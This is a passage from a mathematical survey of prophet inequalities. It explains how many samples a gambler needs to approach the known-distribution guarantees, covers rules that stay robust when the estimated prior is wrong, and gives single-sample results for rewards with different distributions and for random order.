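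Correa and colleagues doubted that similar techniques could work with far fewer than n² samples. They pointed out that even for uniform rewards, estimating the median to within 1/n takes about n² samples, because the median of m samples has a standard deviation of about 1/(2√m).

### A relative error is enough

Rubinstein and colleagues got around this obstacle by requiring less precision at the median. With n = 100, a threshold at the median has level 50. An error of 2 in that level doesn't matter, because the gambler stops almost at once whether the level is 50 or 52, but the same error would matter at level 1.

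Samples provide this kind of accuracy. Suppose the gambler has 10,000 samples and 100 rewards. About 100 samples exceed a threshold at level 1, give or take 10, so the level is off by about 0.1, or 10%. About 5,000 samples exceed the median, give or take 50, so the level there, which is 50, is off by about 0.5, or 1%. Although the absolute error is five times larger at the median, the relative error is ten times smaller, so the threshold with the smallest acceptance probability determines how many samples she needs.

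Their rule starts from the exact acceptance probabilities p_1 ≤ ... ≤ p_n, with those below ε²/n replaced by zero. From m samples, the gambler sets her threshold for reward i as follows:

1. She rounds p_i down to a power of 1+ε.
2. She divides the result by 1+ε once more.
3. She multiplies by m to get a rank, and uses the sample of that rank, counted from the top, as her threshold.

Rounding leaves only a short list of different probabilities to check. For a value that a draw exceeds with probability p, the expected number of samples above it is pm. By the Chernoff bound, the actual number is off by more than a factor of 1+ε with probability at most about e^(-ε²pm/3). This chance of failure falls so fast as p grows that the sum over the whole list depends mainly on the smallest p, which is about ε²/n. Rubinstein and colleagues conclude that

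m = 12·n·ln(1/ε)/ε⁵

samples are enough, which they simplify to O(n/ε⁶). With probability at least 1-ε, every acceptance probability then lies between p_i/(1+ε)³ and p_i.

The extra division in step 2 works like the margin in a confidence bound. It makes all thresholds err on the high side, so the gambler never stops earlier than she would with the exact thresholds, and she reaches every position at least as often. It remains to compare the two rules at a position that both reach. Take any amount v. If v is above the estimated threshold, both rules are equally likely to accept a reward larger than v. If v is below it, the estimated rule accepts such a reward with probability at least p_i/(1+ε)³, and the exact rule with probability at most p_i. (The printed proof divides by (1+ε)³ in two places where it should multiply.)

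For every v, the gambler's chance of getting more than v is therefore at least 1/(1+ε)³ of what it would be with exact thresholds. Integrating over v gives the same bound for her average reward. Allowing for unlucky samples, she earns on average at least (1-ε)/(1+ε)³ of what she would with exact thresholds.

If the thresholds were too low, the loss would also be modest. Under the 0.745 schedule, the acceptance probabilities add up to about 1.37 over the sequence, so raising each one by a small relative amount ε multiplies the chance of reaching any position by roughly e^(-1.37ε) at worst. Erring in only one direction mainly simplifies the proof, because it allows a play-by-play comparison. The proof also works for any other list of acceptance probabilities, as long as none lies strictly between 0 and ε²/n.

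The result settled how the number of samples must grow with n, but its constants are far too large for practical use. With n samples, the rule with the best waiting times guarantees about 0.671. The bound of Rubinstein and colleagues reaches that figure when ε is about 0.025, and the formula then requires about 4.5 billion samples per reward. Their rule may well need far fewer samples than the proof requires.

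### Two benchmarks and their rates

Later work reduced the dependence on ε, but the rates refer to two different benchmarks. The draft textbook *Prophet Inequalities* (Correa, Dütting and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the prophet from the best online policy, which a gambler who knows the distribution finds by backward induction.

The best online policy often earns much more than 74.5% of the prophet's average. In one of the book's examples, two rewards are each worth 1 or 2 with equal probability. The gambler takes the first if it is a 2 and otherwise takes the second, which earns her 1.75 on average, the same as the prophet. With a 74.5% guarantee, she would be sure of averaging only 1.30.

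A rule that earns nearly as much as the best online policy on every distribution is also guaranteed a ratio of nearly 0.745, because the best policy always achieves at least 0.745. The converse is false because the 0.745 schedule does not depend on the distribution's shape, so it can fall short of the best policy on some distributions.

| Goal | Samples needed, up to logarithmic factors |
|---|---|
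| Competitive ratio of at least 0.745 - ε | n/ε |
| Average reward within ε of the best online policy, for rewards between 0 and 1 | n/ε² |

*Optimal Stopping with a Predicted Prior* (2025), which is mainly about estimated distributions that may be arbitrarily wrong, lists these as the best known rates. The first comes from *Sample-Driven Optimal Stopping* by Correa and colleagues, the paper with the best waiting times. It follows from their bound of 0.745·p, where p = β/(1+β). The shortfall from 0.745 is at most 0.745/(1+β), so about 74 samples per reward are enough to come within 0.01. Harada and colleagues state the requirement as order 1/ε samples, where one sample appears to mean a whole earlier play with n rewards. Cristi and Ziliotto, in *Prophet Inequalities Require Only a Constant Number of Samples* (2023), also show that the number of samples per reward need not grow with n. Their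 proof covers random order and an order chosen by the gambler as well.

The rate of n/ε² comes from *Generalizing Complex Hypotheses on Product Distributions* (Guo, Huang and colleagues, 2019). In that paper, the gambler gives each sample the same probability, computes the best policy for the resulting empirical distribution by backward induction, and uses it on the real rewards.

Guo and colleagues first show that about n/ε³ samples are enough, using a proof that rounds all rewards to multiples of ε. They then improve this to n/ε² with a property they call strong monotonicity. It says that if the gambler plans with a pessimistic distribution, one that never overstates the chance of a reward exceeding any given amount, she earns at least as much as she planned.

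We can check this by working backwards from the last reward, where the claim is clear. At an earlier reward X, the gambler receives either X or the result of continuing, which is worth at least the planned value τ. Since she accepts exactly when X exceeds τ, she gets at least the average of max(X, τ), and this average is at least as high for the real rewards as for the planned ones. A pessimistic plan lowers her thresholds, which is safe if she wants to earn at least what she forecast. The safety margin of Rubinstein and colleagues instead raises them, which is safe if she wants to reach each position at least as often as the exact rule does.

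The error ε is absolute, so the guarantee is useful only if ε is small compared with the best policy's average reward. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 but the prophet averages 0.01, an error of 0.01 allows the gambler to earn nothing. Guo and colleagues also give a version for relative errors and unbounded rewards, which yields a ratio of 0.745 with a number of samples proportional to n, up to logarithmic factors.

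### One exact quantile

A seller may have no record of individual valuations but know that 1% of customers accepted last year's price. That price is then a quantile of the distribution, exactly or, if she had many customers, nearly so. Li and colleagues model this as a query in which the gambler names a probability and learns the value that a reward exceeds with that probability. With one query at level 1, she can play the fixed threshold and guarantee 1-1/e.

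They show that she can do better with a single query by also learning from the rewards she rejects. In a long sequence, she asks for the value at level 0.729 and uses it as her threshold for the first 64.9% of the rewards. If none of them exceeds it, she lowers her threshold to the largest reward seen so far, which requires no second query, and accepts the first later reward that beats it.

The rule guarantees at least 0.6718, about the same as the best known rule with n samples. Applying the formula for rare jackpots to these settings gives about 0.673, so the proven figure is nearly exact. Combining the distribution with rare jackpots and the one with nearly equal rewards shows that no other choice of level and switching point can guarantee more than 0.6921.

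The result requires a continuous distribution. If many rewards have the same value, queries at several levels may all return that value. If that value is 1, the gambler can't tell whether every reward is worth 1 or a few are worth a million. If she holds out for more than 1, she may end with nothing, and if she accepts a 1, she may miss almost everything the prophet gets. Flipping a biased coin to decide whether to accept a 1 doesn't help, since she can't work out the right bias.

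The seller may be unable to choose the level, because the only price on record is the one she happened to charge. If she knows its level c, she can adjust the switching point, and Li and colleagues calculate that she still beats 1-1/e for any c between 0.5 and 1. For c above 1, she should never switch, because switching would lower a threshold that is already too low. The fixed threshold then guarantees her only (1 - e^(-c))/c, which drops below 1/e at about c = 2.5. A price that is too high is much easier to correct. At c = 0.5, a fixed threshold guarantees only 0.393, but she can raise the guarantee above 0.632 by switching to the best reward seen so far as her threshold.

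## What if the learned distribution is wrong?

The estimation errors in the previous section come from chance and shrink as the gambler collects more samples, but more samples don't help if they come from the wrong population. For example, a seller may have estimated her customers' valuations from last year's sales or from sales in another city, and her estimate may be far from the distribution she now faces. She needs a rule that benefits from a good estimate and still earns something when the estimate is wrong.

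The consistency of such a rule is its competitive ratio when the estimate is exactly right. Its robustness is its worst-case competitive ratio over all pairs of a true distribution and an estimate. The secretary rule ignores the estimate, so its consistency and robustness are both 1/e. For long sequences, no rule has consistency above 0.745, and no rule has robustness above 1/e, because a gambler with a worthless estimate can do no better than one without samples. We write β' for the robustness the gambler wants.

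### Why full trust gives no guarantee

In an example from *Optimal Stopping with a Predicted Prior*, the estimate is uniform between 2 and 3, but the true rewards are uniform between 0 and 1. With 100 rewards, the fixed threshold computed from the estimate is 2.99. No reward reaches it, so the gambler earns nothing, while the prophet averages 0.99. The fixed threshold has consistency 1-1/e and robustness 0.

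Backward induction does a little better here, because it always accepts the last reward, which is worth 0.5 on average. But if each true reward is 1 with a tiny probability and otherwise 0, the gambler still waits for the last reward and earns, on average, only 1/100 of what the prophet earns.

An estimate that is too low does the same damage. If every true reward lies above the estimated range, the gambler accepts the first one. When most of the prophet's average comes from rare, very large rewards, the gambler again gets only 1/n of that average.

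### How quickly small errors hurt

These estimates are wildly wrong, and one might hope that a nearly correct estimate costs little. Dütting and Kesselheim (2019), in *Posted pricing and prophet inequalities with inaccurate priors*, consider all the standard distances between distributions and derive tight bounds for the standard pricing techniques. Two of these distances compare the curves P(X ≤ x):

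- The Kolmogorov distance is the largest vertical gap between the two curves.
- The Lévy distance also tolerates small sideways shifts. It is the smallest ε for which the curves agree up to a shift of ε sideways and ε vertically.

If every customer would pay $0.49 but the seller believes they would pay $0.50, the Kolmogorov distance is 1 and the Lévy distance is only 0.01. *Prophet Inequality with Conservative Prediction* (Brüstle, Cohen and Leonardi, 2026) summarizes the known result that, in stopping problems with rewards between 0 and 1, an error of ε in either distance lowers performance by at most an additive nε.

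*Pandora with Inaccurate Priors* (Banihashem, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proves a bound of this kind for a related problem in which a searcher pays to open boxes. The argument carries over to the gambler. Suppose she uses the best policy for some distribution, and we replace that distribution at one position with another at Kolmogorov distance ε. A reward x at that position is worth the larger of x and the value of continuing. This never grows faster than x, so the replacement changes her average reward by at most ε. If we make the replacements one position at a time, from first to last, the later rewards at each step still follow the distribution her policy was designed for, and the total change is at most nε.

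Suppose she uses the best policy for the estimate. On the true distribution, this policy earns at most nε less than it does on the estimate. On the estimate, it earns at least as much as the truly best policy, which earns at most nε less on the estimate than on the true distribution. She therefore loses at most 2nε by using the estimate. With 100 rewards, this bound is 0.1 when ε = 0.0005, but when ε = 0.01 it is 2, which is too large to be useful.

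The factor n is unavoidable if the gambler wants a guarantee on the ratio. In *Prophet and Secretary at the Same Time*, Kehne and Kesselheim (2025) measure the error by the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any set of values. They show that an error of order 1/n can make an estimate nearly useless. Suppose there are a million rewards, each of them 0 with probability 99.9%, and the estimate says that all rewards are 0. The total variation distance for each reward is only 0.001, but the estimate contains no information about the thousand or so nonzero rewards. If these follow a hard distribution from the impossibility result without samples, the gambler can't get much more than 1/e. As with thresholds learned from samples, the relative error must be small as well as the absolute error.

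### A rule with three phases

*Optimal Stopping with a Predicted Prior* therefore makes no assumption about the size of the error. In its rule, the gambler accepts a reward only if it is the best so far and also passes a test based on the estimate. For the test, she uses the estimate to calculate the probability that a new draw would exceed the reward, and she accepts if this probability is small enough. The test becomes easier over time, in three phases:

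1. Until a fraction λ1 of the sequence has passed, she accepts nothing.
2. Between λ1 and λ2, she accepts a reward that is the best so far and passes the test.
3. After λ2, she accepts any reward that is the best so far.

The borders are the two solutions of

-λ · ln λ = β'.

For β' = 0.3, λ1 ≈ 0.168 and λ2 ≈ 0.613. With 100 rewards, the gambler skips about the first 17, applies the test until about the 61st, and ignores the estimate from then on.

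The left-hand side of the equation is the probability that the secretary rule takes the largest reward when its exploration phase has length λ. If the estimate is far too low, every reward passes the test, and the gambler plays the secretary rule with λ = λ1. If it is far too high, no reward passes, and she plays the rule with λ = λ2. One exploration phase is too short and the other too long, but with either she takes the largest reward with probability 0.3.

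No estimate can do worse than these two. Fix any n values and let them arrive in random order. Raising the largest value's percentile under the estimate can only help the gambler, because that value then passes the test more easily, while raising the other values' percentiles can only hurt her, because she may stop at one of them first. Since the largest value can't have a lower percentile than the others, the worst case is that all n values have the same percentile. The test never gets harder over time, so they all begin to pass at the same time λ, between λ1 and λ2. The gambler is then playing the secretary rule with an exploration phase of length λ. Her chance of taking the largest reward first rises with λ and then falls, so it is smallest at λ1 or λ2, where it equals β'.

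The proof depends on the rule that the gambler accepts a reward only if it is the best so far. Without this rule, a gambler whose estimate is too low would accept the first reward after λ1, whatever its value.

As β' increases, the borders move towards each other. At β' = 1/e they meet at λ = 1/e, which removes the middle phase and leaves the secretary rule. At β' = 0 the borders are 0 and 1, so the test applies throughout and the rule has no guarantee against wrong estimates.

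### What the rule earns when the estimate is right

The consistency depends on how the test changes during the middle phase. For expected reward, *Optimal Stopping with a Predicted Prior* gives a condition that the test must satisfy and finds numerically that β' = 0.01 allows a consistency of about 0.691. Solving the same condition for β' = 0.3 gives about 0.606. In that case, the level of the test starts at 0 and rises to 0.2 after a quarter of the sequence, 1.5 halfway through and 3.1 at the end of the middle phase.

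The gambler can get some robustness more simply by choosing at random, before play, between the secretary rule and the 0.745 rule. For β' = 0.3, the gambler would have to choose the secretary rule with probability 82%.

| Robustness β' | λ1 | λ2 | Consistency, coin flip | Consistency, three phases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0015 | 0.990 | 0.735 | 0.691 |
| 0.3 | 0.168 | 0.613 | 0.437 | 0.606 |
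| 1/e | 0.368 | 0.368 | 0.368 | 0.368 |

At β' = 0.3, the three-phase rule is far better. At 0.01, the coin flip is better, because the 0.745 rule, unlike the three-phase rule, can accept a reward that isn't the best so far. A gambler who wants only a little robustness can play the three-phase rule for β' = 0.3 with probability 1/30 and the 0.745 rule otherwise, which gives her robustness 0.01 and consistency 0.740.

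If the gambler cares only about her chance of taking the largest reward, there is an explicit formula. Her consistency is

β' + ∫ from λ1 to λ2 of ∫ from s to 1 of e^(-γt/(1-s)) / t dt ds,

with γ ≈ 0.804. This equals 0.580 for β' = 0, the best possible with a known distribution, and about 0.513 for β' = 0.3. She gives up less than seven percentage points when the estimate is right and gains a 30% chance of success when it is worthless. No other test improves both numbers, as long as the gambler fixes it in advance and accepts only rewards that are the best so far.

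### A single threshold in the middle phase

Kehne and Kesselheim independently found a similar rule. It has the same three phases and borders, but the threshold in the middle phase stays at level 1. The gambler finds this threshold by simulating many draws from the estimate and taking the one with the right rank. If she has enough real samples, she can use them directly, and the robustness guarantee holds even if an adversary chose the samples.

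They state a consistency of β' + e^(-λ1) - e^(-λ2), which is 0.603 for β' = 0.3. The formula is correct for β' = 0 and β' = 1/e, but between these values it is too high when jackpots are rare. Suppose a jackpot arrives at time t in the middle phase. The gambler is still playing if the best earlier reward came before λ1 or lies below the threshold, which has probability

λ1/t + (1 - λ1/t) · e^(-t).

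She never accepts in the first phase, and in the last phase the probability is λ1/t + ((λ2 - λ1)/t) · e^(-t). Over the whole sequence, she gets an average of only 54.7% of the jackpots, so the consistency can't be 0.603.

The error is easy to repair because the robustness doesn't depend on the threshold. A stricter threshold, at level 0.68, gives a consistency of about 0.596, so a single threshold is almost as good as the changing test at β' = 0.3.

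### No rule attains both best values

A cleverer rule might conceivably have consistency 0.745 and robustness 1/e at once. Kehne and Kesselheim prove that none does, even if the gambler adapts to the rewards she sees. (Brüstle and colleagues cite the paper for the opposite claim.)

The proof starts from an estimated distribution on which no rule earns more than 0.745 of the prophet's average. To come close to that share, the gambler must usually accept the first reward above a certain high value b if it arrives in the first few percent of the sequence. But in the true distribution, rewards above b may be common, and there may be rare jackpots worth far more. The gambler then usually stops early and misses the jackpot. Watching the rewards doesn't protect her, because she must decide at the first reward above b, before she can tell how common such rewards are.

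For a rule with robustness 1/e, the proven upper bound on consistency is only about four billionths below 0.745, whereas the three-phase rules with that robustness have a consistency of just 1/e. The best possible consistency could be almost anywhere between these two values.

*Optimal Stopping with a Predicted Prior* proves the corresponding result for the chance of taking the largest reward: no rule achieves both 0.580 and 1/e. In the proof, the true distribution is the estimate cut off at an unknown maximum. The rewards so far show only that this maximum is at least as high as the best of them, so the gambler can't tell whether a larger reward is still possible.

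Neither three-phase rule changes its test in response to the rewards. A gambler who has skipped 17 rewards could check whether they look like draws from her estimated distribution, and trust the estimate more or less accordingly. How such checks would affect the guarantee is an open question.

### Rewards with different distributions

All of this relies on the rewards being i.i.d., which lets the gambler fall back on the secretary rule. Kehne and Kesselheim point out that robustness can be at most of order 1/n if the rewards have different distributions and arrive in a fixed order. For example, the true rewards could be 1, 100, 10,000 and so on until they drop to 0 at an unknown point, and a gambler with a worthless estimate can only guess where to stop.

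Brüstle and colleagues avoid this by assuming that the distributions are correct and that only an additional prediction is uncertain. Before play, the gambler receives a number that is at most the largest reward M and at least αM. She accepts the first reward that reaches both this number and a base threshold computed from the distributions. If she doesn't know α, her guarantee is 1/2 when the prediction is useless and 3/4 when it is perfect. If she knows α, the best possible guarantee is 1/(2-α), and she can achieve it.

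If the prediction may exceed M by any amount, however, consistency and robustness add up to at most 1. A gambler who guarantees 1/2 when the prediction is wrong then can't guarantee more than 1/2 when it is right.

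## What does one sample per distribution give when the rewards differ?

If each reward has its own distribution and the order is fixed, the gambler can't rely on the secretary rule and needs some data about every distribution. One sample from each is enough to guarantee half the prophet's expected reward, which is the most she could guarantee even if she knew all n distributions. A seller who meets n kinds of customer therefore needs a record of only one past customer of each kind to get this guarantee.

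If the rewards arrive in random order, the gambler can hope for more than 1/2, but one sample from each distribution is no longer enough to match the best guarantee known for full knowledge. In both settings, it can matter whether she knows which sample came from which distribution.

### The largest sample as a threshold

The gambler takes the largest of her n samples as a fixed threshold and accepts the first reward above it. In 2014, Pablo Azar, Robert Kleinberg and Matthew Weinberg showed that one sample from each distribution is enough for a ratio of 1/4, and they left open whether 1/2 is possible. Wang (2018) proved in *The Prophet Inequality Can Be Solved Optimally* that it is, and Rubinstein and colleagues published the proof in the form that follows.

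Assume that ties don't occur. We can draw two values from each distribution and flip a fair coin to decide which is the sample and which is the reward. This gives the same joint distribution as drawing the samples first and the rewards later. It is therefore enough to fix the 2n values and compare the gambler's and the prophet's expected rewards over the coin flips alone.

We sort the values as W_1 > W_2 > ... > W_2n. The pivotal index J is the first position in this list whose value has its partner from the same distribution above it. The J-1 values above W_J all come from different distributions, so their coins are independent. W_J shares its partner's coin, so it is a reward exactly when its partner is a sample.

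The prophet gets W_1 if it is a reward, which has probability 1/2. He gets W_2 if W_1 is a sample and W_2 a reward, with probability 1/4, and so on down to W_(J-1). If the J-1 largest values are all samples, W_J must be a reward and he gets that. His average is

W_1/2 + W_2/4 + ... + W_(J-1)/2^(J-1) + W_J/2^(J-1).

The gambler gets nothing if W_1 is a sample, because no reward exceeds it. If the j largest values are rewards and the next one is a sample, that sample is her threshold, and she accepts one of the j rewards above it. At worst she gets W_j. If the J-1 largest values are all rewards, W_J is a sample and she gets at least W_(J-1). Her average is therefore at least

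W_1/4 + W_2/8 + ... + W_(J-2)/2^(J-1) + W_(J-1)/2^(J-1).

Each of the gambler's terms up to W_(J-2) is exactly half of the prophet's corresponding term. Her last term equals his term for W_(J-1), so it exceeds half of that term by W_(J-1)/2^J. This excess is more than W_J/2^J, which is half of his final term. She therefore earns at least half of his average for every set of 2n values, and so at least half of his average over all draws.

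Suppose the two draws are 9 and 4 from the first of three distributions, 7 and 6 from the second, and 12 and 1 from the third. The sorted list is 12, 9, 7, 6, 4, 1, and the pivotal index is 4, because 6 is the first value whose partner is larger. The table gives the chance that each player ends up with each value if the gambler always gets the smallest reward above her threshold.

| Value | Prophet's chance | Gambler's chance at worst |
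|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 9 | 1/4 | 1/8 |
| 7 | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| 6 | 1/8 | 0 |
| Average reward | 9.875 | 5 |

Half of the prophet's average is 4.94, and the gambler averages slightly more than that. In the order given, her average is higher still, at 5.25, because when 12, 9 and 7 are all rewards, the 9 arrives before the 7 and she takes it.

### Why 1/2 is the right target

Even a fully informed gambler can guarantee no more than 1/2 here, because a sure reward may come before a rare jackpot. The target of 1-1/e applies to i.i.d. rewards and to random order. Knowing more than one sample from each distribution therefore can't improve the worst-case guarantee, whereas in the i.i.d. game n samples can't match full knowledge. More information can still help her on particular distributions. For example, with one sample each, she ends with nothing in exactly half of all plays, even if all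 the rewards are nearly equal and any of them would be a good choice.

The guarantee is stronger than the usual one in two ways. As Wang observes, the proof assumes that the gambler gets the smallest reward above her threshold, so it also holds against an adversary who looks at all the values and then arranges the rewards in the worst order, from smallest to largest. And it holds for probabilities as well as averages. Ezra (2024), in *Prophet Inequality from Samples*, gives a short proof of this for a fixed order. Let F(x) be the probability that the largest reward is at most x. The largest sample s has the same distribution as the largest reward. If s is above x, the gambler gets more than x whenever she stops, which has probability 1 - F(s). If s is below x, she gets at least x with probability at least (1 - F(x))·F(s)/F(x), because a lower threshold makes her less likely to reach a large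 reward. Since F(s) is uniform between 0 and 1, averaging over s gives

F(x)·(1 - F(x))/2 + (1 - F(x))²/2 = (1 - F(x))/2.

For every amount x, she therefore gets at least x with at least half of the prophet's probability.

Wang shows that multiplying the largest sample by any constant other than 1 before using it as the threshold destroys the guarantee. This differs from the case of known distributions, where the gambler can use half of the prophet's average. If the constant is above 1 and the only reward is always worth 1, she never accepts it. If the constant is below 1, suppose the first reward is always 1 and the second is an enormous jackpot with probability 1/100 and otherwise 0. Her threshold is below 1 unless the jackpot appeared among her samples, so she takes the first reward and misses 99% of the jackpots. With the unscaled threshold, the first reward ties with its own sample and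 she rejects it in half of the random tie-breaks, so she gets half of the jackpots. The rule works because a reward and its own sample are equally likely to be the larger, and rescaling removes that symmetry.

### When some samples are missing

A seller may have no record at all for some kinds of customer. Gravin, Li and Tang, in *Optimal Prophet Inequality with Less than One Sample*, model this by letting the gambler see each of the n samples with probability p, independently. They prove that the best possible ratio is

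p/(1+p).

This is 1/2 at p = 1, 1/3 at p = 1/2 and 1/11 at p = 1/10. Kaplan and colleagues found the same formula in the limit for a gambler who faces arbitrary values in an adversarial order and has pn samples in total.

To see where it comes from, suppose one reward is a jackpot that dwarfs everything else. Any other value is a reward with probability 1/2, a sample that she sees with probability p/2, and a sample that she doesn't see with probability (1-p)/2. Unseen samples have no effect on play. She is sure to reach the jackpot if the largest of the remaining values is a seen sample, because no other reward then passes her threshold. If the coins are independent, this has probability

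(p/2) / (p/2 + 1/2) = p/(1+p).

The coins are not independent when the largest remaining values come from the same distribution. In an example by Gravin and colleagues, the first reward is uniform between 1 and 2, and the second is a jackpot of 10,000 with probability 1/100 and otherwise 0. A gambler who uses the largest sample she sees as her threshold reaches the jackpot only if she sees the first distribution's sample and it exceeds the first reward. This happens with probability p/2, which is 1/4 at p = 1/2, although 1/3 is possible. When p is small, this rule gets about half as many jackpots as the best rule.

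Gravin and colleagues fix this by randomizing. When the first reward above the threshold comes from the same distribution as the threshold, the gambler accepts it with probability 2p/(1+p) and otherwise waits for the next reward above the threshold. In the example with p = 1/2, she now also reaches the jackpot in a third of the plays in which she sees the sample and the first reward exceeds it. Her chance rises to 1/4 + 1/12 = 1/3. At p = 1 she always accepts, so the rule is the same as the original. A longer case analysis covers any number of nearly equal top values, and the matching upper bound needs only instances in which the single largest value matters.

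The repaired rule requires the gambler to know which distribution her largest sample came from. With one sample from every distribution, she could do without this information.

### More samples, but no labels

Extra samples can't hurt a gambler who knows which distribution each came from, because she can keep one per distribution and ignore the rest. Ezra considers a gambler who receives k samples from each of the n distributions as an unlabeled pool of kn values. Labels may be missing because a shop recorded its sale prices but not the buyers, or because a regulator lets a platform keep only anonymous statistics. At k = 1 the pool contains exactly one value from each distribution, so the missing labels don't matter. With larger k, she can no longer pick out one sample from each, and n values drawn at random from the pool will usually include several from some distributions and none from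 others.

Ezra proves that for every sufficiently large k, no rule guarantees more than about 0.4997 from such a pool. So the gambler can guarantee less with a much larger pool than with her n samples, even though the pool gives a very accurate estimate of the average of the n distributions.

The proof uses six rewards in a fixed order. The first is always 0.9. The last may be a jackpot of k^4 with probability 1/k³, too rare to show up in the pool except with negligible probability, and if it exists it adds k to the prophet's average. The second, third and fourth rewards come in two versions:

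- one of them is always 1 and the other two are always 0;
- each of them is 1 with probability 1/3 and otherwise 0.

In both versions the pool contains about k ones. The exact number fluctuates more in the second version, which could reveal which version is being used, so the fifth reward is 1 with a tiny probability that Ezra varies to hide the difference.

In the version with a sure 1, the gambler must stop at the 1 with probability close to 1/2. If the probability is above 0.5005, she misses the jackpot too often when there is one, and if it is much below 1/2, she earns too little when there isn't. She also can't accept the 0.9 more than 1% of the time, because she gives up a sure 1 each time she does.

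She can't tell the versions apart, so she must behave the same way in the second one. There, with probability 8/27, none of the three rewards is a 1, and she ends with almost nothing because she has rejected the 0.9. With probability 12/27, exactly one of them is a 1, and she accepts it about half the time. Even if she always gets a 1 in the remaining 7/27 of plays, her average is at most 0.485. The prophet takes the 0.9 when there is no 1 and averages 0.970, so her share of the prophet's average is at most 0.4993. With labels, she would see that none of the three distributions offers a sure 1 and would accept the 0.9 more often.

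The loss is tiny, and with these numbers the argument needs k well above a hundred million. It shows that a sample-based guarantee need not improve as the data set grows, but it doesn't settle whether 1/2 is possible with two or three unlabeled samples per distribution.

The simple rules lose much more. Suppose the gambler uses the sample of a fixed rank in the pool as her threshold. For large k, this fixes the threshold's level q, which is the average number of rewards above it when the distributions differ. In the i.i.d. game q determines how often she stops, but here it does not. A level of 0.567 may come from one reward that passes with probability 0.567. It may also come from many rewards that each pass very rarely, and then she stops with probability only 1 - e^(-0.567) = 0.433.

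For any fixed threshold, the gambler's share is at least the smaller of the probability that some reward passes and the probability that none does. Ezra shows that the probability that none passes lies between 1 - q and e^(-q). The best choice of q is about 0.567, where e^(-q) = q. It guarantees a share of 0.433 however the distributions divide up the level, and no other rank guarantees more. The best ratio from a large unlabeled pool is therefore between 0.433 and 0.4997.

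### Random order and the two-sided cards

In the prophet secretary problem, the rewards arrive in uniformly random order and the gambler is told which distribution each one comes from. The instance that forces 1/2, with a sure reward of 1 and a rare jackpot worth 1 on average, is much less harmful here. Half the time the gambler sees the jackpot's outcome first and loses nothing, so she averages 1.5 against the prophet's 2. For known distributions, one fixed threshold guarantees 1-1/e in random order, as it does for i.i.d. rewards.

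Correa, Cristi and colleagues (2019) prove a guarantee of 0.635 with one sample from each distribution in *The Two-Sided Game of Googol and Sample-Based Prophet Inequalities*. They turn the coin-flip argument into a card game. An adversary writes two numbers on each of n cards, one per side, and a coin flip for each card decides which side faces up. The gambler sees all the upper sides, then turns the cards over in random order and may stop at any number she has just revealed. The upper sides are her samples and the hidden sides are her rewards, so any guarantee for the card game also holds for the original game.

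When she turns over a card, its sample disappears from view and the reward takes its place. She always has n visible numbers, much as the rule with fresh-looking samples always kept n-1 values. This suggests three rules:

- Full window: she accepts a reward that exceeds all n samples.
- Open window: she accepts a reward that is the largest of the n numbers now visible.
- Closed window: she accepts such a reward only if it also exceeds the number on the back of its own card.

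None of the three rules guarantees more than 1/2 on its own, as two examples show. Let ε be tiny. With cards {1, 0} and {ε, ε²}, the prophet's average comes almost entirely from plays in which the 1 is hidden and the 0 on the same card is visible. If an open-window gambler turns over the other card first, she accepts ε or ε² at once, so she gets the 1 only if its card comes first. With cards {1, 1-ε} and {ε, 0}, the prophet gets about 1 in every play. A gambler using either of the other rules rejects 1-ε when the 1 is visible, so she gets nothing in half of the plays.

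The rules also differ when the largest values are all on different cards, as they usually are for i.i.d. rewards. The full-window rule then catches ln 2, or 69%, of rare jackpots but stops in only half of all plays. The closed-window rule stops in 69% of plays but catches only 61% of the jackpots. Exactly j-1 samples exceed the largest reward with probability 1/2^j. The gambler then stops exactly when all j-1 of those cards come before the card with the largest reward, which has probability 1/j. Her total probability of stopping is therefore the sum of 1/(j·2^j) over all j, which is ln 2.

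Correa and colleagues let the gambler choose one of the three rules at random before play, with probability 27% for the full window and 36.5% for each of the other two.

| Rule | Share with {1, 0} and {ε, ε²} | Share with {1, 1-ε} and {ε, 0} | Share of rare jackpots, top values on different cards | Stopping probability, top values on different cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full window | 0.750 | 0.500 | 0.693 | 0.500 |
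| Closed window | 0.750 | 0.500 | 0.614 | 0.693 |
| Open window | 0.500 | 1.000 | 0.614 | 0.693 |
| Random choice | 0.659 | 0.682 | 0.635 | 0.641 |

The mixture works because no set of cards is bad for all three rules. To prove the guarantee, Correa and colleagues compute the exact probability that each rule takes each value. They then show that for every j, the mixture takes one of the j largest values with probability at least 0.635 times the prophet's. The exact constant is

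(4 - 5·ln 2)/(5 - 6·ln 2) ≈ 0.6352.

This guarantee barely exceeds 1-1/e, but it holds for arbitrary distributions. At the time, it also beat the best guarantee for i.i.d. rewards with n samples. If the top values are known to be on different cards, a single rule does slightly better. The gambler keeps using each sample for another 11% of the sequence after its reward arrives, which gives her 0.643. This rule is between the closed window, which drops a sample as soon as its reward arrives, and the full window, which never drops it. It earns only 1/2 on the cards {1, 1-ε} and {ε, 0}, where the top two values are on the same card.

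The i.i.d. game is a special case of random order, so its upper bound of ln 2 (about 0.693) for n samples also applies here, as *Prophet Upper Bounds for Online Matching and Auctions* (2024) points out. The best ratio with one sample per distribution therefore lies between 0.635 and 0.693. In October 2026, Feng and colleagues still listed 0.635 as the best known guarantee.

### One more bit for the largest reward

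In the companion problem, the gambler wants only to maximize her chance of taking the largest reward. The best possible guarantee for rules that only compare values is now known exactly. The closed window guarantees a probability of 0.453. Nuti and Vondrák raised this to 0.5009 in 2023 and showed that no comparison rule can guarantee more than about 0.5024, the limit for i.i.d. rewards. Li's *Exact Tightness for Single-Sample Max-Prob Prophet Secretary* (November 2026) gives a rule that matches this limit for every number of rewards.

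Nuti and Vondrák's gambler accepts a reward only if it is the best so far and comes late enough. How late it must come depends on how many samples exceed it. If none do, it can come at any time, and the more there are, the shorter the final stretch in which she would accept it. Li also compares the reward with the sample from its own distribution. If that sample is larger than the reward and at least two samples in total exceed the reward, the final stretch shrinks by 30%.

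The extra comparison barely hurts when rewards are i.i.d. and n is large, because a very large value's partner is then almost always much smaller. It helps when an adversary pairs large values with one another. Without it, Li finds numerically that such pairings push the success probability about 0.00002 below the limit. The improvement is tiny, but it comes entirely from knowing which sample was drawn from the same distribution as the current reward.

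### How many samples replace full knowledge?

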